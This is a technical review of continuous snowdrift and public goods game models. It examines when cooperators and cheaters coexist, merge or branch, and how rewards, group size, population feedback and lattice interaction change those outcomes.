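If every value of c2 that keeps costs rising and every permitted pair of payoffs are given equal weight, the mixture holds in about 28% of cases and merges in 72%. This supports the claim as a statement about the model's parameters. But half of all cases have accelerating costs, where the mixture can never hold. Among the cases with decelerating costs, it holds in 56%. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on counting accelerating costs as often as decelerating ones.

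These percentages are not frequencies in nature, because the costs that organisms and people face are not spread evenly over a range. A task with a high start-up cost for everyone may be common in one setting and rare in another. The same caution applies to *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, whose abstract states that investments "often" diversify from a uniform start. That claim is compatible with the percentages, since it concerns how mixtures arise and they concern whether existing mixtures last, but neither is based on measured cost curves.

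## Are players better off split or merged, and what do rewards change?

Merging raises the average payoff in many snowdrift games, including the drivers' game, but lowers it in others. Players always gain from sharing the work more evenly, but they may lose overall if the population does less work than before.

### Average investment

In a mixture of full cooperators and cheaters, the average investment equals n̂, the share of cooperators. After merging, everyone invests x̂. Sasaki and Okada derive a formula for the difference, which simplifies to

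x̂ − n̂ = k(½ − n̂), where k = (b2 − c2)/(2b2 − c2).

A mixture merges when b2 is less than c2. Since b2 is also negative, k is between 0 and 1, so x̂ lies between n̂ and one half. Merging therefore raises average investment when cooperators are in the minority and lowers it when they are in the majority.

With linear costs, k is ½, so average investment moves halfway from n̂ to ½. For the drivers with b = 1, c = 0.8 and c2 = 0, it rises from 0.333 to 0.417. If c2 is only just above b2, k is close to 0 and average investment hardly changes.

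### Average payoff

Let x̄ be the average investment in a population and V the variance. With quadratic curves, the population's average payoff is

W̄ = (payoff if everyone invested x̄) − (c2 − 2b2)V.

In every game where a population merges or branches, c2 − 2b2 is positive, so uneven investment lowers the average payoff for a given amount of work. The variance in investment, V, is n̂(1 − n̂) in the classical mixture and zero in a merged population.

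If every driver did a third of the work, each would earn 0.467. In the mixture, their average payoff is only 0.333, so the uneven split lowers it by 0.133. Merging removes this loss, and the rise in investment from 0.333 to 0.417 adds another 0.075, bringing the average payoff to 0.542.

The next table makes the same comparison for five games that merge. The last two use the cost curve c1 = 4.6 and c2 = 1.

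| Game | Average investment, mixture | Average investment, merged | Average payoff, mixture | Average payoff, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, linear costs (c2 = 0) | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Drivers who tire (c2 = 0.4) | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Sasaki and Okada's merging simulation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.65 | 3.25 |
| S − P = 1.5, R − T = −1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 4.26 | 4.76 |
| S − P = 2, R − T = −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 6.08 | 5.74 |

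Drivers who tire double their payoff by merging. They each earn more than the 0.6 they would get if they all dug fully, because then every driver would have to do the exhausting last part of the job. In the third game, the amount of work stays the same, so the whole gain comes from sharing it evenly. In the fourth, players invest less but still earn more. In the last, they invest so much less that the loss outweighs the gain from sharing.

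Merging can lower the average payoff only if cooperators start out in the majority. If they are in the minority, merging raises investment and evens it out, and both changes increase the average payoff. The quadratic benefit curve fits the road-clearing game when c is more than two thirds of b. Cooperators are then in the minority, so merging always raises the drivers' average payoff.

Sasaki and Okada mapped where merging lowers investment or payoff, and called these outcomes "second best equilibria". With c1 = 4.6 and c2 = 1, merging lowers investment in three quarters of the permitted area on their payoff map, and lowers the average payoff in about one quarter.

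### Why selection allows a loss

In the last game in the table, a full cooperator who cuts investment to 0.995 gains about 0.011 and lowers its partner's payoff by about 0.022. This variant spreads because it earns more than the others, even though the pair's total payoff falls. Each later step towards x̂ also benefits the player who takes it.

Hauert points out that selection favours individuals with above-average fitness but need not raise the average. Each player's fitness depends on what the others do, so a successful variant can leave everyone else worse off.

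Even when merging helps, it does not lead to the best uniform investment. Drivers with linear costs would average a payoff of 0.675 if they each invested 0.75, but they settle at an investment of 0.417 because half the benefit of any further digging would go to the partner.

### When a split pays

Branching usually lowers payoffs. In Doebeli and Hauert's branching game, players earn 3.02 when they all invest 0.6, and 2.69 after they split into cooperators and cheaters. Average investment falls only slightly, to 0.586, so most of the loss comes from the uneven split.

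Sasaki (2016), in *Evolution of cooperation and costly incentives in the continuous snowdrift game*, states that branching on its own can bring only a negligible increase in cooperation and lowers the average payoff. The drivers with c2 = −0.4 are a counterexample. They converge on an investment of 0.25, where each earns 0.30, and then split. Average investment rises by a third, to 0.333. The average payoff also rises to 0.333, because the gain from the extra work is larger than the loss from dividing it unevenly.

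These drivers would gain much more from splitting if they could choose their partners. One driver who clears the whole drift bears a cost of 0.8, while two who each clear half bear a total of 1.0, because both have to get started. If every cooperator met a cheater, the average payoff would be 0.6. But when drivers meet at random, only four ninths of pairs contain one of each.

Stark examines games in which a cooperator and a cheater together earn more than two cooperators, so S + T exceeds 2R. The highest total payoff then requires a split, and players who meet repeatedly could share it by taking turns cheating. In the road-clearing game, S + T equals 2R.

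### Two views of fairness

Branching leads to the "tragedy of the commune", which risks conflict over unequal contributions. Sasaki and Okada are more hopeful about merging, and conclude that gradual evolution can promote "social inequity aversion" in joint ventures that might otherwise cause such conflict.

Both views concern contributions, since cooperators and cheaters in a mixture earn the same on average. But their payoffs differ within individual encounters. When a driver who cooperates meets one who cheats, the cooperator earns 0.2 and the cheater earns 1. After merging, both members of every pair do the same work and receive the same payoff.

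"Inequity aversion" is nevertheless a misleading name for this. In economics, the term means a dislike of unequal outcomes, which can lead people to give up some of their own payoff to reduce inequality. The players in this model have no such preference. They copy whoever has a higher payoff. Each step towards equal contributions raises the payoff of the player who takes it, so the same process could happen in bacteria.

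Merging can make contributions equal and still lower everyone's payoff, as it does in the last game in the table. The drivers with c2 = −0.4 earn more after they split, although two thirds of them then do no work. Whether people would accept such a split depends on how much they mind unequal effort, which the payoffs do not include.

### Paying into a reward pool

So far, each player has had only one trait that can evolve, the investment. Sasaki added a second, a donation between 0 and 1 to a pool that rewards investment. Two players first donate and then invest in the snowdrift game. Each unit donated lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and adds 1.75 to the pool. The players divide the pool in proportion to their investments, so a player who invests nothing receives none of it.

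Donating creates a new opportunity to cheat. A player who invests but does not donate can still collect rewards that a partner's donations provide. Researchers call such players second-order free riders.

When everyone invests the same amount, each player gets half the pool. A donor then recovers only 0.875 of each unit donated, so donations decline to zero. (Sasaki's printed condition for this decline compares the full 1.75 with the cost, but the payoff formula shows that the comparison should use half of it.)

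After branching, the high investors get more than half the pool when they meet low investors. They begin to profit from donating when their average share exceeds 1/1.75, or about 57%. In Sasaki's game, which uses the coefficients from Sasaki and Okada's branching simulation, this happens once the two branches reach about 0.64 and 0.36.

The calculation begins with everyone investing and donating the maximum. It then goes through four stages:

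1. Investment falls to 0.5 and donations fall to zero.
2. The population splits into high and low investors.
3. The high investors start to donate while their investment is still rising, and eventually they invest and donate the maximum.
4. The low investors, whose investment has been falling, begin to invest more again and settle at about 0.29. They donate nothing.

Low investors settle at an intermediate level rather than falling to zero because the first bit of investment increases their share of the pool the most. Someone who invests 0.29 with a full investor receives 22% of the pool.

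In the final population, a full investor gets back about 1.08 units for each unit it donates, averaged over both kinds of partner. Full investors who stopped donating (second-order free riders) would therefore do slightly worse, so they cannot invade. A low investor would get back only about 0.6 units per unit donated, so it has no reason to donate.

The payoff formula implies that about 58% of the final population are full investors. Average investment rises from 0.5 before the split to about 0.70 after it, and the average payoff rises from 2.6 to about 3.4. Without the pool, the same split would have lowered the average payoff to 2.3.

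More than half of the increase from 2.6 to 3.4 comes directly from the pool, which pays out 75% more than the players put in. The rest comes from higher investment. If the pool paid out only what it received, donors would on average get back less than they gave, because part of each donation would go to their partners. The model therefore shows how a reward scheme can start if it pays out more than it takes in, but not if it only redistributes payoffs.

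Sasaki concludes that branching can promote rewards and merging cannot. This is true once a population has merged, because all shares of the pool are then equal, but it is less clear while a mixture is still merging. A full cooperator who meets a cheater gets the entire pool, so in a mixture with equal numbers of each, a donor would recover about 1.31 per unit donated. Donations would spread at first, and the outcome would depend on whether they spread quickly enough to alter the merging. Sasaki's calculation covers only a branching game that starts from a uniform population.

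### Rewarding consistency

Rewards can also cause a split. Glaubitz and Fu (2023), in *Evolutionary branching and consistency in human cooperation*, studied groups that play several rounds and receive a benefit in each round if enough members cooperate. A player's strategy is the probability of cooperating. Without incentives, the payoff changes linearly with this probability, so strategies tie in the same way as in the probabilistic snowdrift game.

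A reward for cooperating in every round breaks the tie. With two rounds, someone who cooperates half the time earns the reward with probability one quarter. If half the players always cooperate and the rest never do, half the population earns it, even though the overall rate of cooperation is the same. The reward therefore favours extreme strategies, and the population splits into "volunteers" and "free-riders". Larger rewards can instead lead everyone to cooperate.

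By contrast, punishing players who cheat in every round keeps the population uniform. With two rounds, someone who cooperates half the time has a three-quarters chance of escaping punishment, so players who mix cooperation and cheating have an advantage. A large enough punishment can also start cooperation in a population of cheaters.

The split becomes less stable when players have more strategies. Glaubitz and Fu let players choose separate probabilities of cooperating in the first round, in the second round after cooperating, and in the second after cheating. Players respond only to their own earlier move. The population first evolves players who choose at random in the first round and then repeat their choice. It then splits into volunteers and free-riders, one branch collapses, and the cycle starts again.

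A player who chooses once and sticks to that choice is as consistent as a volunteer or a free-rider, so players no longer need to split into two types to get the reward. But the split can last if a player's tendencies to cooperate in the two rounds are correlated, so the result depends on how easily players can change their behavior in one round without changing it in the other.

In another version, players can redistribute some of the group's benefit to consistent cooperators. As in Sasaki's model, this trait gains an advantage only after the population has split. Volunteers then evolve to redistribute more and free-riders to redistribute nothing. If there is no upper limit on redistribution, the free-riders die out. They return when the amount redistributed drifts so low that cheating is advantageous again.

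### What incentives cost

An incentive that increases cooperation does not necessarily make players better off. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) analyses rewards and punishments from both peers and institutions, and finds cases where cooperation is high but total welfare has fallen. Providing the incentives can reduce welfare by more than the extra cooperation increases it.

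*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) compares institutions that support different groups of cooperators. Supporting cooperators who punish maintained cooperation most effectively, but punishment destroyed more value than reward did. Supporting cooperators who neither reward nor punish did not raise welfare, because cheaters exploited them. Rewards raise welfare easily in Sasaki's model partly because the pool creates value with every donation.

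### When norms are part of the payoff

People may also cooperate because they believe it is right. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues, 2025) adds such motives to the road-clearing game. Players gain satisfaction from acting on the beliefs they express and from conforming to others. They copy players with higher total utility, which combines this satisfaction with material payoffs. The weight each player gives to norms can also evolve.

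With b = 1.5 and c = 1, material payoffs alone would lead to 50% cooperation. In simulations where the population split, about 65% of players almost always cooperated and gave nearly all the weight to norms. About a third almost never cooperated and cared almost entirely about material payoffs.

This split does not depend on the curvatures b2 and c2, because players cooperate with some probability rather than contributing part of the work. It also affects fairness differently. With 65% cooperators, the cheaters average a material payoff of about 0.98 and the cooperators only about 0.83. Satisfaction from following the norm makes up the difference, so the two groups can coexist even though the cooperators remain materially poorer.

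Zimmaro and colleagues then raised b from 1 to 3 and increased c in proportion. Cooperation declined because higher stakes made material payoffs more important relative to norms. Scaling b and c together does not change the outcome in the quadratic snowdrift game.

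## Do other benefit curves, larger groups or ecological feedback change the answer?

Comparing b2 with c2 answers the question only when the benefit and cost curves are quadratic, players interact in pairs and population size has no effect. But the same reasoning applies to any benefit and cost curves. Intermediate investors cannot invade a mixture of cooperators and cheaters if none of them would earn more than the two established types.

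### A test for any two curves

As before, a rare player who invests y in a mixture with a share n̂ of cooperators earns

W(y) = n̂·B(1 + y) + (1 − n̂)·B(y) − C(y).

At y = 0 and y = 1 this equals the population average, W̄. The mixture is safe if W(y) is no higher than W̄ at any investment in between. (Where the two are exactly equal, a variant has no advantage but can still spread by chance.)

Small variants test only the ends of this curve. They fail if

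W′(0) < 0 and W′(1) > 0,

and they succeed if either inequality points the other way. The first condition means that a cheater who starts to do a little work pays more for it than it brings in, averaged over both kinds of partner. The second means that a cooperator who skips the last bit of work loses more than it saves. For the drivers with c2 = −0.4, the first bit of digging brings in 1.1 per unit of effort and costs 1.2, while the last bit brings in 0.5 and costs 0.4, so the mixture passes at both ends.

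With quadratic curves, a mixture that resists variants close to its two end strategies also resists every variant between them. With other curves, a rare variant's payoff can fall below the population mean W̄ near both ends but rise above it somewhere in between. Such a mixture resists variants that differ slightly from its strategies but can be invaded by one that differs more.

Any game in which the benefit rises ever more slowly with total investment and the cost is linear or accelerating fails the test, whatever the exact formulas. As functions of y, B(1 + y) and B(y) both bend downwards, so any weighted average of them does too. Subtracting a cost that is straight or bends upwards preserves this bend. The curve W(y) therefore lies above the level line joining its two ends, and every intermediate investor earns more than W̄.

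Brown and Vincent (2008) reached a matching result in *Evolution of cooperation with shared costs and benefits*. When benefits decelerate and costs accelerate, the evolutionarily stable outcome in their games is an intermediate level of cooperation. With other combinations of curves, cooperators and non-cooperators can coexist.

Their games also let the recipient of help bear part of the helper's cost, which can weaken a mixture. If a partner bears a fraction s of each player's cost, only the remaining 1 − s affects how much that player invests. The quadratic test becomes b2 > (1 − s)c2. The drivers with b2 = −0.3 and c2 = −0.4 fail it once partners bear more than a quarter of each other's costs, because the cost each driver still bears then levels off less sharply than the benefit.

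Brown and Vincent call cooperation robust when small changes in incentives, or in the starting population, produce small changes in the amount of cooperation. They find robust cooperation at stable intermediate investments and at branching points. Cooperation is fragile at repelling points, where a small change can switch a population between full cooperation and none.

This kind of robustness concerns how much work a population does, but the division of that work can change abruptly. As c2 rises past −0.3 in the drivers' game, a population with one third full cooperators gives way to one in which everybody does about a third of the work, while average investment stays almost the same. However, when c2 falls below −0.5, the amount of cooperation drops abruptly from one third to zero, because a population of cheaters cannot start to invest in small steps.

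### When half a road is no use

When costs are linear, the argument against a mixture of cooperators and cheaters requires each additional unit of effort to add less benefit than the last. The original snowdrift story may not meet this condition, because a half-cleared road can be as useless as a blocked one.

Suppose both drivers get a benefit of 1 if their combined digging reaches 1, and nothing otherwise. Digging costs 0.8 per unit of effort. A full cooperator always gets home and earns 0.2. A cheater gets home only with a cooperator, so the two types earn the same on average when 20% of the population cooperates. A driver who does half the work also gets home only with a cooperator, and so earns 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 on average. Other intermediate investors also do worse than cheaters, because partial digging has a cost but never gets anyone home who would otherwise be stuck. None of them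 can invade the mixture, whether costs are linear, accelerating or decelerating.

The same game has a second stable outcome. If everyone digs exactly half the drift, each pair just clears the road and each driver earns 0.6, three times as much as in the mixture. Anyone who digs less gets stuck, and anyone who digs more wastes the effort. Neither the mixture nor the uniform population can invade the other while rare, so which one persists depends on the population's history.

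### Branches that stop early

With quadratic curves, diverging branches evolve to the largest and smallest possible investments. Hauert's tutorial on the origin of cooperators and defectors gives two examples with other curves. Both use a logarithmic cost, C(x) = ln(1 + gx), which flattens as the investment x grows.

For any smooth curves in a game between pairs, a singular investment x̂ is a branching point if

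2B″(2x̂) < C″(x̂) < B″(2x̂),

where the double prime denotes curvature at that point. Since curvature now varies along each curve, the same game can have singular investments of different kinds.

In the first example, the benefit is a multiple of the square root of total investment, and there is a branching point as well as a repelling point near 4. With B(z) = √z and g = 0.6, the branching point is at 0.70 and the repelling point is at 3.97. At 0.70, the curvature is −0.151 for the benefit and −0.179 for the cost, which is within the branching window. At 3.97, the curvatures are −0.011 and −0.032, so the cost levels off more than twice as sharply as the benefit and a uniform population moves away from that point.

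A population that starts between the two points falls to an investment of 0.70 and splits. In Hauert's simulation, the upper branch then climbs past the repelling point to the maximum investment. The repelling point applies only to a uniform population, in which a player who invests 3 has a partner who also invests 3. After the split, many of the high investors' partners contribute very little, which makes further investment worth more to the high investors.

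The lower branch cannot reach zero with this square-root benefit curve, because the curve is infinitely steep there. When two complete cheaters meet, either would gain by contributing a little. If players can invest at most 5, the low investors settle at about 0.16. A mixture of cooperators and complete cheaters therefore fails the test at zero investment, but a mixture of high and low investors survives.

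In the second example, the benefit approaches a ceiling exponentially and the upper branch stops short of the maximum investment. Hauert's simulation shows it levelling off at around 2.1. The curves B(z) = 5(1 − e^(−z)) and C(x) = ln(1 + 10x) behave similarly. Investment in a uniform population declines to zero if it starts below 0.20, and otherwise evolves to 0.68, where the population branches. The lower branch falls to zero. The upper branch stops at 2.0, where the benefit is so close to its ceiling that investing more is not worth the cost. About 34% of the population become high investors, and W(y) is below average at every investment other than 0 and 2.0, so no variant can invade, however large the mutation.

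With these curves, a mixture can fail the test without its two types merging, which never happens in the quadratic game. For example, a mixture that starts with cooperators who invest 3 and cheaters who invest nothing fails the test because the cooperators gain by investing less. But they cut back only to 2.0, and the cheaters still invest nothing. Failing the test shows that the original types will change, but whether they merge depends on the payoffs at the investment levels they pass through.

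### Larger groups

Now let N players share the benefit of their total investment, while each still bears the cost of their own. A variant who invests y among residents who invest x receives

B(y + (N − 1)x) − C(y),

and the selection gradient is D(x) = B′(Nx) − C′(x).

If everyone invests slightly more, the group's total rises N times as fast as each player's investment. The gradient therefore slopes downwards at x̂, as convergence requires, when N·B″ is less than C″. If only the variant invests more, the total rises by just that player's increase, so x̂ is a fitness minimum when C″ is less than B″. Branching requires both:

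N·B″(Nx̂) < C″(x̂) < B″(Nx̂).

With quadratic curves this is N·b2 < c2 < b2, so the window widens as groups grow.

The test for an established mixture does not depend on the group size N when the curves are quadratic. Averaging over the possible numbers of cooperating partners, from 0 to N − 1, changes the payoff's coefficient of y but leaves its coefficient of y² at b2 − c2. The payoff must still equal W̄ at y = 0 and y = 1, so the advantage of an intermediate investor is again −(b2 − c2)·y(1 − y).

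Group size does change the share of cooperators, which becomes

n̂ = (S − P) / (2|b2|(N − 1)).

Here S − P is still a lone cooperator's gain, B(1) − C(1). Doubling the number of partners halves the share of cooperators, so a player meets the same number of cooperators on average.

The following table shows two of the games with c1 = 4.6 and c2 = −1 as group size increases and their curves stay fixed.

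| Payoff differences in pairs | Group size | Uniform population | Cooperators in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| S − P = 0.7, R − T = −0.3 | 2 | Rises to 1 | 70% |
| | 3 | Branches at 0.2 | 35% |
| | 4 | Branches at 0.1 | 23% |
| S − P = 0.3, R − T = −0.3 | 2 | Goes to 0 or 1, depending on the start | 50% |
| | 3 | Falls to 0 | 25% |
| | 4 | Falls to 0 | 17% |

The mixture of cooperators and cheaters resists invasion by intermediate investors in every row. In larger groups, a population can no longer evolve to full investment by everyone, because a player with two or three full cooperators as partners gains too little from the last part of a full contribution. Larger groups do not help a population of cheaters start cooperating, because the gradient at zero investment is b1 − c1 whatever the group size.

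With linear costs, C″ is zero, so branching would require the benefit curve to bend both downwards and upwards at the same point. A uniform population therefore cannot branch, whatever the group size. *Evolutionary stability in continuous nonlinear public goods games* (Molina and Earn, 2016) analysed this case for benefits that level off throughout and for S-shaped benefits, which accelerate before they level off.

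Their condition for cooperation depends on two levels of total group investment. Between the lower and upper totals, investing an extra unit raises a player's payoff, and outside that range it lowers it. Populations that start near an equal share of the upper total evolve towards it, and once everyone invests that amount, no slightly different variant can invade. An equal share of the lower total is a repelling point, which populations evolve away from. In one of their examples, with an S-shaped benefit curve and groups of six, the formula puts the repelling point at about 6.0 per player and the stable investment at about 9.5, so a population that starts below 6.0 stops investing altogether.

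Molina and Earn also showed that the stable investment persists even when variants with similar investments arrive in large numbers, for example by migration. Variants whose investment is close enough to the residents' do worse on average, whatever share of the population they make up. These theorems apply to populations whose residents all invest the same amount, so they do not rule out lasting mixtures such as the one on the half-cleared road.

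### Groups of varying size

Group size usually varies in nature. *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation* shows that this variation can prevent branching. One simulation uses the 2004 branching game (b2 = −1.4, c2 = −1.6) but replaces the pairs with equal numbers of one-member and three-member groups. The average group still has two members and investment still converges on 0.6, but the population no longer splits.

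In this version, the benefit depends on the group's average contribution. In a group of k, a player who invests one more unit raises the average by 1/k. For that player, the slope of the benefit shrinks by a factor of k and the curvature by a factor of k². A quarter of the players are alone and three quarters are in groups of three. The average of 1/k is therefore 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as in pairs, so investment still converges on 0.6. The average of 1/k² is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3, compared with 1/4 in pairs.

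The benefit curve therefore bends a third more sharply for an individual player than in pairs, as if b2 were −1.87. That is below c2, so players who invest 0.6 now do better than any variant. By the same calculation, an established mixture of cooperators and cheaters would balance at about 63% cooperators, but intermediate investors would do better than both, and the two types would merge. Enough variation in group size always removes branching in games of this kind.

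This result holds only when the benefit depends on the average contribution, as when members divide a harvest equally. The paper's abstract states it for all games whose payoff is a benefit minus a cost, which is too broad. If the benefit depends on the total contribution, as with a cleared road that everyone can use, an extra unit of work adds the same amount to the total in a group of any size. For quadratic curves, variation in group size then doesn't affect the comparison of b2 with c2. The same game with groups of one or three would still branch, at an investment of about 0.38, if the benefit depended on the total.

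Multiplying benefits and costs can reverse the effect, as in the paper's model of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium*. When these amoebas starve, they gather into a fruiting body with a stalk that helps spores disperse, and a strain can leave the others to build the stalk. In the model, payoff is the benefit multiplied by a factor that falls as the player invests more.

Variation in group size strengthens any curvature in the benefit curve. If costs are subtracted from the benefit, a population can branch into high and low investors only when the benefit levels off, and variation hinders branching by strengthening that curvature. If costs multiply the benefit, players who invest more keep a smaller fraction of what the group produces, so a population can converge on an intermediate investment even when the benefit accelerates. Variation then strengthens the acceleration, which favours players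 who invest very little or very much.

The *Dictyostelium* example has an average group size of 7.5. If all groups are the same size, the average of 1/k is 0.13 and the population does not branch. By the paper's stability condition, branching begins once variation raises that average above about 0.35. (One passage in the paper gives the effects of accelerating and decelerating benefits the wrong way round, but its formula and this example agree.)

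### When payoffs determine population size

In the models so far, crowding affects everyone equally, so the number of players has no effect on which strategy spreads. *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics* (Hauert, 2006) describes how it can have an effect by changing the size of the groups. In a sparse population, an attempt to gather N players may bring together only a few of them.

In the usual public goods game, players contribute to a pool, the pool grows by a factor r, and all participants divide it equally. Each unit a player invests returns r divided by the number of participants to that player, so investing brings a net gain in groups smaller than r and a net loss in larger ones. If payoffs also determine how many offspring players have, cooperators make the population denser, which enlarges the groups and gives cheaters the advantage. When cheaters become common, the population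 thins out, groups shrink, and investing brings a net gain again. This feedback can let two fixed types coexist even though the pool grows in direct proportion to what players put in.

Parvinen (2010), in *Adaptive dynamics of cooperation may prevent the coexistence of defectors and cooperators*, let the amount of cooperation evolve in small steps in such a population. When r is low, selection always favours players who contribute less. Contributions fall until the population drops below an Allee threshold, a density below which it can only shrink, and dies out, an outcome called evolutionary suicide. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) explain that this can happen when an evolving trait reaches a point where the population's stable size disappears. Each successful variant spreads because it does better than the current residents, even if the population can't sustain itself once that variant takes over.

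When r is higher, the population instead converges on a single intermediate contribution. Because a variant's fitness changes linearly with its contribution, every variant does equally well once the population gets there. The same tie occurs in the probabilistic snowdrift game, and a slight curve in the benefit removes it. If players' benefits level off as they receive more, no nearby variant can invade a population at the intermediate contribution. The population can branch only if the benefit accelerates, at least locally.

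That is the opposite of the requirement in the ordinary snowdrift game, and the feedback explains the difference. Without feedback, a population converges to a branching point because the benefit levels off. In Parvinen's model the population converges even when payoffs are linear, so changes in density and group size must cause the convergence, and the benefit can accelerate without driving the population away from the branching point.

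Branching does not guarantee that cooperators and cheaters will keep coexisting there. Parvinen gives an example in which a population splits and later goes extinct as the two types continue to evolve.

### Cheaters that keep producers alive

Cheaters prevent a similar extinction in *Cheating Promotes Coexistence in a Two-Species One-Substrate Culture Model* (2022). The model has two kinds of microbe that feed on cellulose. Producers release an enzyme that breaks the cellulose down into sugar. Cheaters release no enzyme and live on sugar that diffuses away from the producers. The growth and death rates come from published measurements of *E. coli*.

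On their own, the producers evolve towards extinction. Mutants that make less enzyme grow faster and take over, so the sugar supply shrinks and the population declines gradually, reaching zero when investment in the enzyme falls to 0.0004. With cheaters present, both microbes persist in substantial numbers until investment falls below a threshold of 0.0005, where the producers suddenly collapse. The paper treats this threshold as evolutionarily stable because producers that invest less can no longer establish themselves.

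Coexistence also depends on how fast sugar diffuses. Below a rate of about 0.05, the cheaters starve and the producers then resume their slow decline. Above about 0.37, the producers lose too much sugar to the cheaters and both die out.

Two assumptions matter most here. The first is that cheaters cannot evolve, so the model excludes the possibility that they start to make a little enzyme and merge with the producers. The second is that all producers draw on the same local supply of sugar, so a mutant that makes less enzyme has as much sugar as its neighbours but uses fewer resources. Among themselves, the producers are in a continuous prisoner's dilemma, so their investment in the enzyme keeps falling, although the paper calls the interaction a snowdrift game.

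The rescue is fragile. Just below the threshold, a mutant that makes less enzyme still grows faster than other producers at any given level of sugar, but the population it takes over fails. In the simulations, producers recover if their investment rises above the threshold again before the remaining sugar runs out, which requires a suitable mutant to appear in time.

### Players who can stay out

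People can often decline to take part in a joint project. *Unchecked strategy diversification and collapse in continuous voluntary public good games* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2015) models this choice by giving each player two evolving traits, the amount they invest and the probability that they join. Players who stay out receive a small fixed payoff. In the main simulations, a population of 10,000 plays in groups of up to five, contributions triple in value, and the payoff for staying out is 1.

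Investment and participation rise and fall in a cycle. When participants invest more than 0.5, joining gives a higher payoff than staying out, so participation rises. Once players join more than about 54% of the time, groups are so large that investors get back less than they put in, so investment falls. Joining then becomes less attractive, the groups shrink, and investment recovers. With infinitely small mutations, a population near the centre of this cycle would circle it forever. In the simulations, mutations have a finite size, and slightly different strategies can coexist during parts of the cycle, which moves the population towards the centre. In one run it reached the centre after about 70,000 steps.

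At the centre, a rare player's payoff doesn't depend on how much it invests or how often it joins. Every strategy therefore does equally well, and the population spreads out by chance into what Sasaki and colleagues call a cloud. They proved that the centre remains stable as long as players who invest more tend to join less often. If chance reverses this correlation, the population's average moves away from the centre and strategies no longer do equally well. Selection then quickly eliminates most of them, and the cycle starts again.

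In one run, the population split into near-full cooperators and near-complete cheaters. The two groups coexisted for almost 30,000 steps, until one vanished by chance and the remaining players soon converged on a single strategy. Because payoffs in this game are linear, selection had neither driven the groups apart nor protected either of them, although midway through the run they could easily have been mistaken for a stable mixture. Curved benefits or costs would give selection a direction at the centre.

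## Does coexistence survive local interaction, chance and large mutations?

Cooperators and cheaters can coexist when players interact only with their neighbours, but there are usually fewer cooperators, and they disappear if cooperation is very costly. Chance can remove either type from a small population. In populations of a thousand or more, this can take longer than any realistic period, as long as the two types invest very different amounts.

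### Cooperators on a grid

Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that interaction between neighbours often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game and sometimes eliminates it. In the prisoner's dilemma it increases cooperation, because cooperators can survive by clustering.

Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, traced the difference to the shapes of the clusters. Their players fill a square grid (a lattice), and each plays the road-clearing game with its eight neighbours and adds up the payoffs. As in the branching and merging simulations, players copy others who have earned more, but here they can copy only neighbours. Each run starts with a small block of cooperators among cheaters.

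The drivers with b = 1 and c = 0.8 show why compact blocks do not last. A lone cooperator earns 0.2 from each of its eight neighbours, or 1.6 in total, while each cheater beside it earns only 1. The cheaters therefore copy the cooperator. Suppose this has produced a straight row of cooperators:

- The cooperator at the end of the row earns 2.0 and the cheaters beyond it earn 1, so the row gets longer.
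- A cooperator in the middle earns 2.4, but a cheater alongside touches three cooperators and earns 3, so the row tends to break there.

A thicker block of cooperators is also vulnerable wherever its edge is uneven. A cheater who touches five cooperators earns 5, while a cooperator surrounded entirely by cooperators earns 4.8. The cooperators end up in thin, branching clusters.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator bears the cost of eight donations and gets nothing back, so cooperators need other cooperators nearby. Near the highest cost at which they survived in the simulations, they needed clusters of about 60. In the snowdrift game, Fu and colleagues found that a single cooperator could start an invasion whenever a larger group could.

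In their results for the snowdrift game with b = 1, nearly everyone cooperates when c is below about 0.18, a share slightly above n̂. Between that cost and c = 0.875, the share of cooperators is below n̂, often by more than ten percentage points. Above c = 0.875, cooperators disappear, although with random meetings they would still make up 22% of the population at that cost.

The last threshold follows from the payoffs of a lone cooperator, who earns 8(b − c), and its cheating neighbours, who each earn b. The cooperator earns at least as much as each neighbour only if c is at most 7b/8.

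These results hold when players sometimes copy a neighbour who has earned less. The timing of updates can matter more, at least for players who cooperate with some probability. In one of EvoLudo's examples, such players cooperate about 10% of the time on a lattice where everyone updates at once, compared with 30% when they meet at random. When players update one at a time, the lattice increases cooperation instead.

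### Small steps among neighbours

In *Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity*, Hauert and Doebeli (2021) let investments evolve among 10,000 players, each with four neighbours, on a 100 × 100 lattice. One offspring in a hundred mutates, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Hauert (2021) gives these settings in interactive simulations that accompany the paper.

The main simulations use death–birth updating. A random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site, with chances proportional to their birth rates. Selection strength, set at 1, 10 or 100, determines how much payoffs affect those rates. In the version that Luo and colleagues use, the birth rate is exp(selection strength × average payoff). Raising a player's average payoff by 0.01 then increases its birth rate by 1% at strength 1, and multiplies it by 2.7 at strength 100.

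Invasion fitness is harder to calculate on a lattice because a rare variant's offspring settle next to it. Researchers use pair approximation, which tracks how often each type has each other type as a neighbour and ignores larger patterns. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find how strongly variants cluster while they are still rare. With k neighbours each, the chance that a variant's neighbour is also a variant quickly settles at about 1/(k − 1), which is one third when k is 4.
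2. Use this figure to estimate the payoffs of the players who compete for each empty site.
3. Subtract the rate at which variants lose sites from the rate at which they gain them.

Let U(y, x) be the payoff of a player who invests y with a partner who invests x. For four neighbours and weak selection, the variant's invasion fitness is proportional to

11U(y, x) + 5U(y, y) − U(x, y) − 15U(x, x).

With random meetings, it would be U(y, x) − U(x, x). The lattice adds U(y, y) because variants meet each other even when they are rare in the population. It subtracts U(x, y) because residents beside a variant share the benefit of its investment and compete with it for sites.

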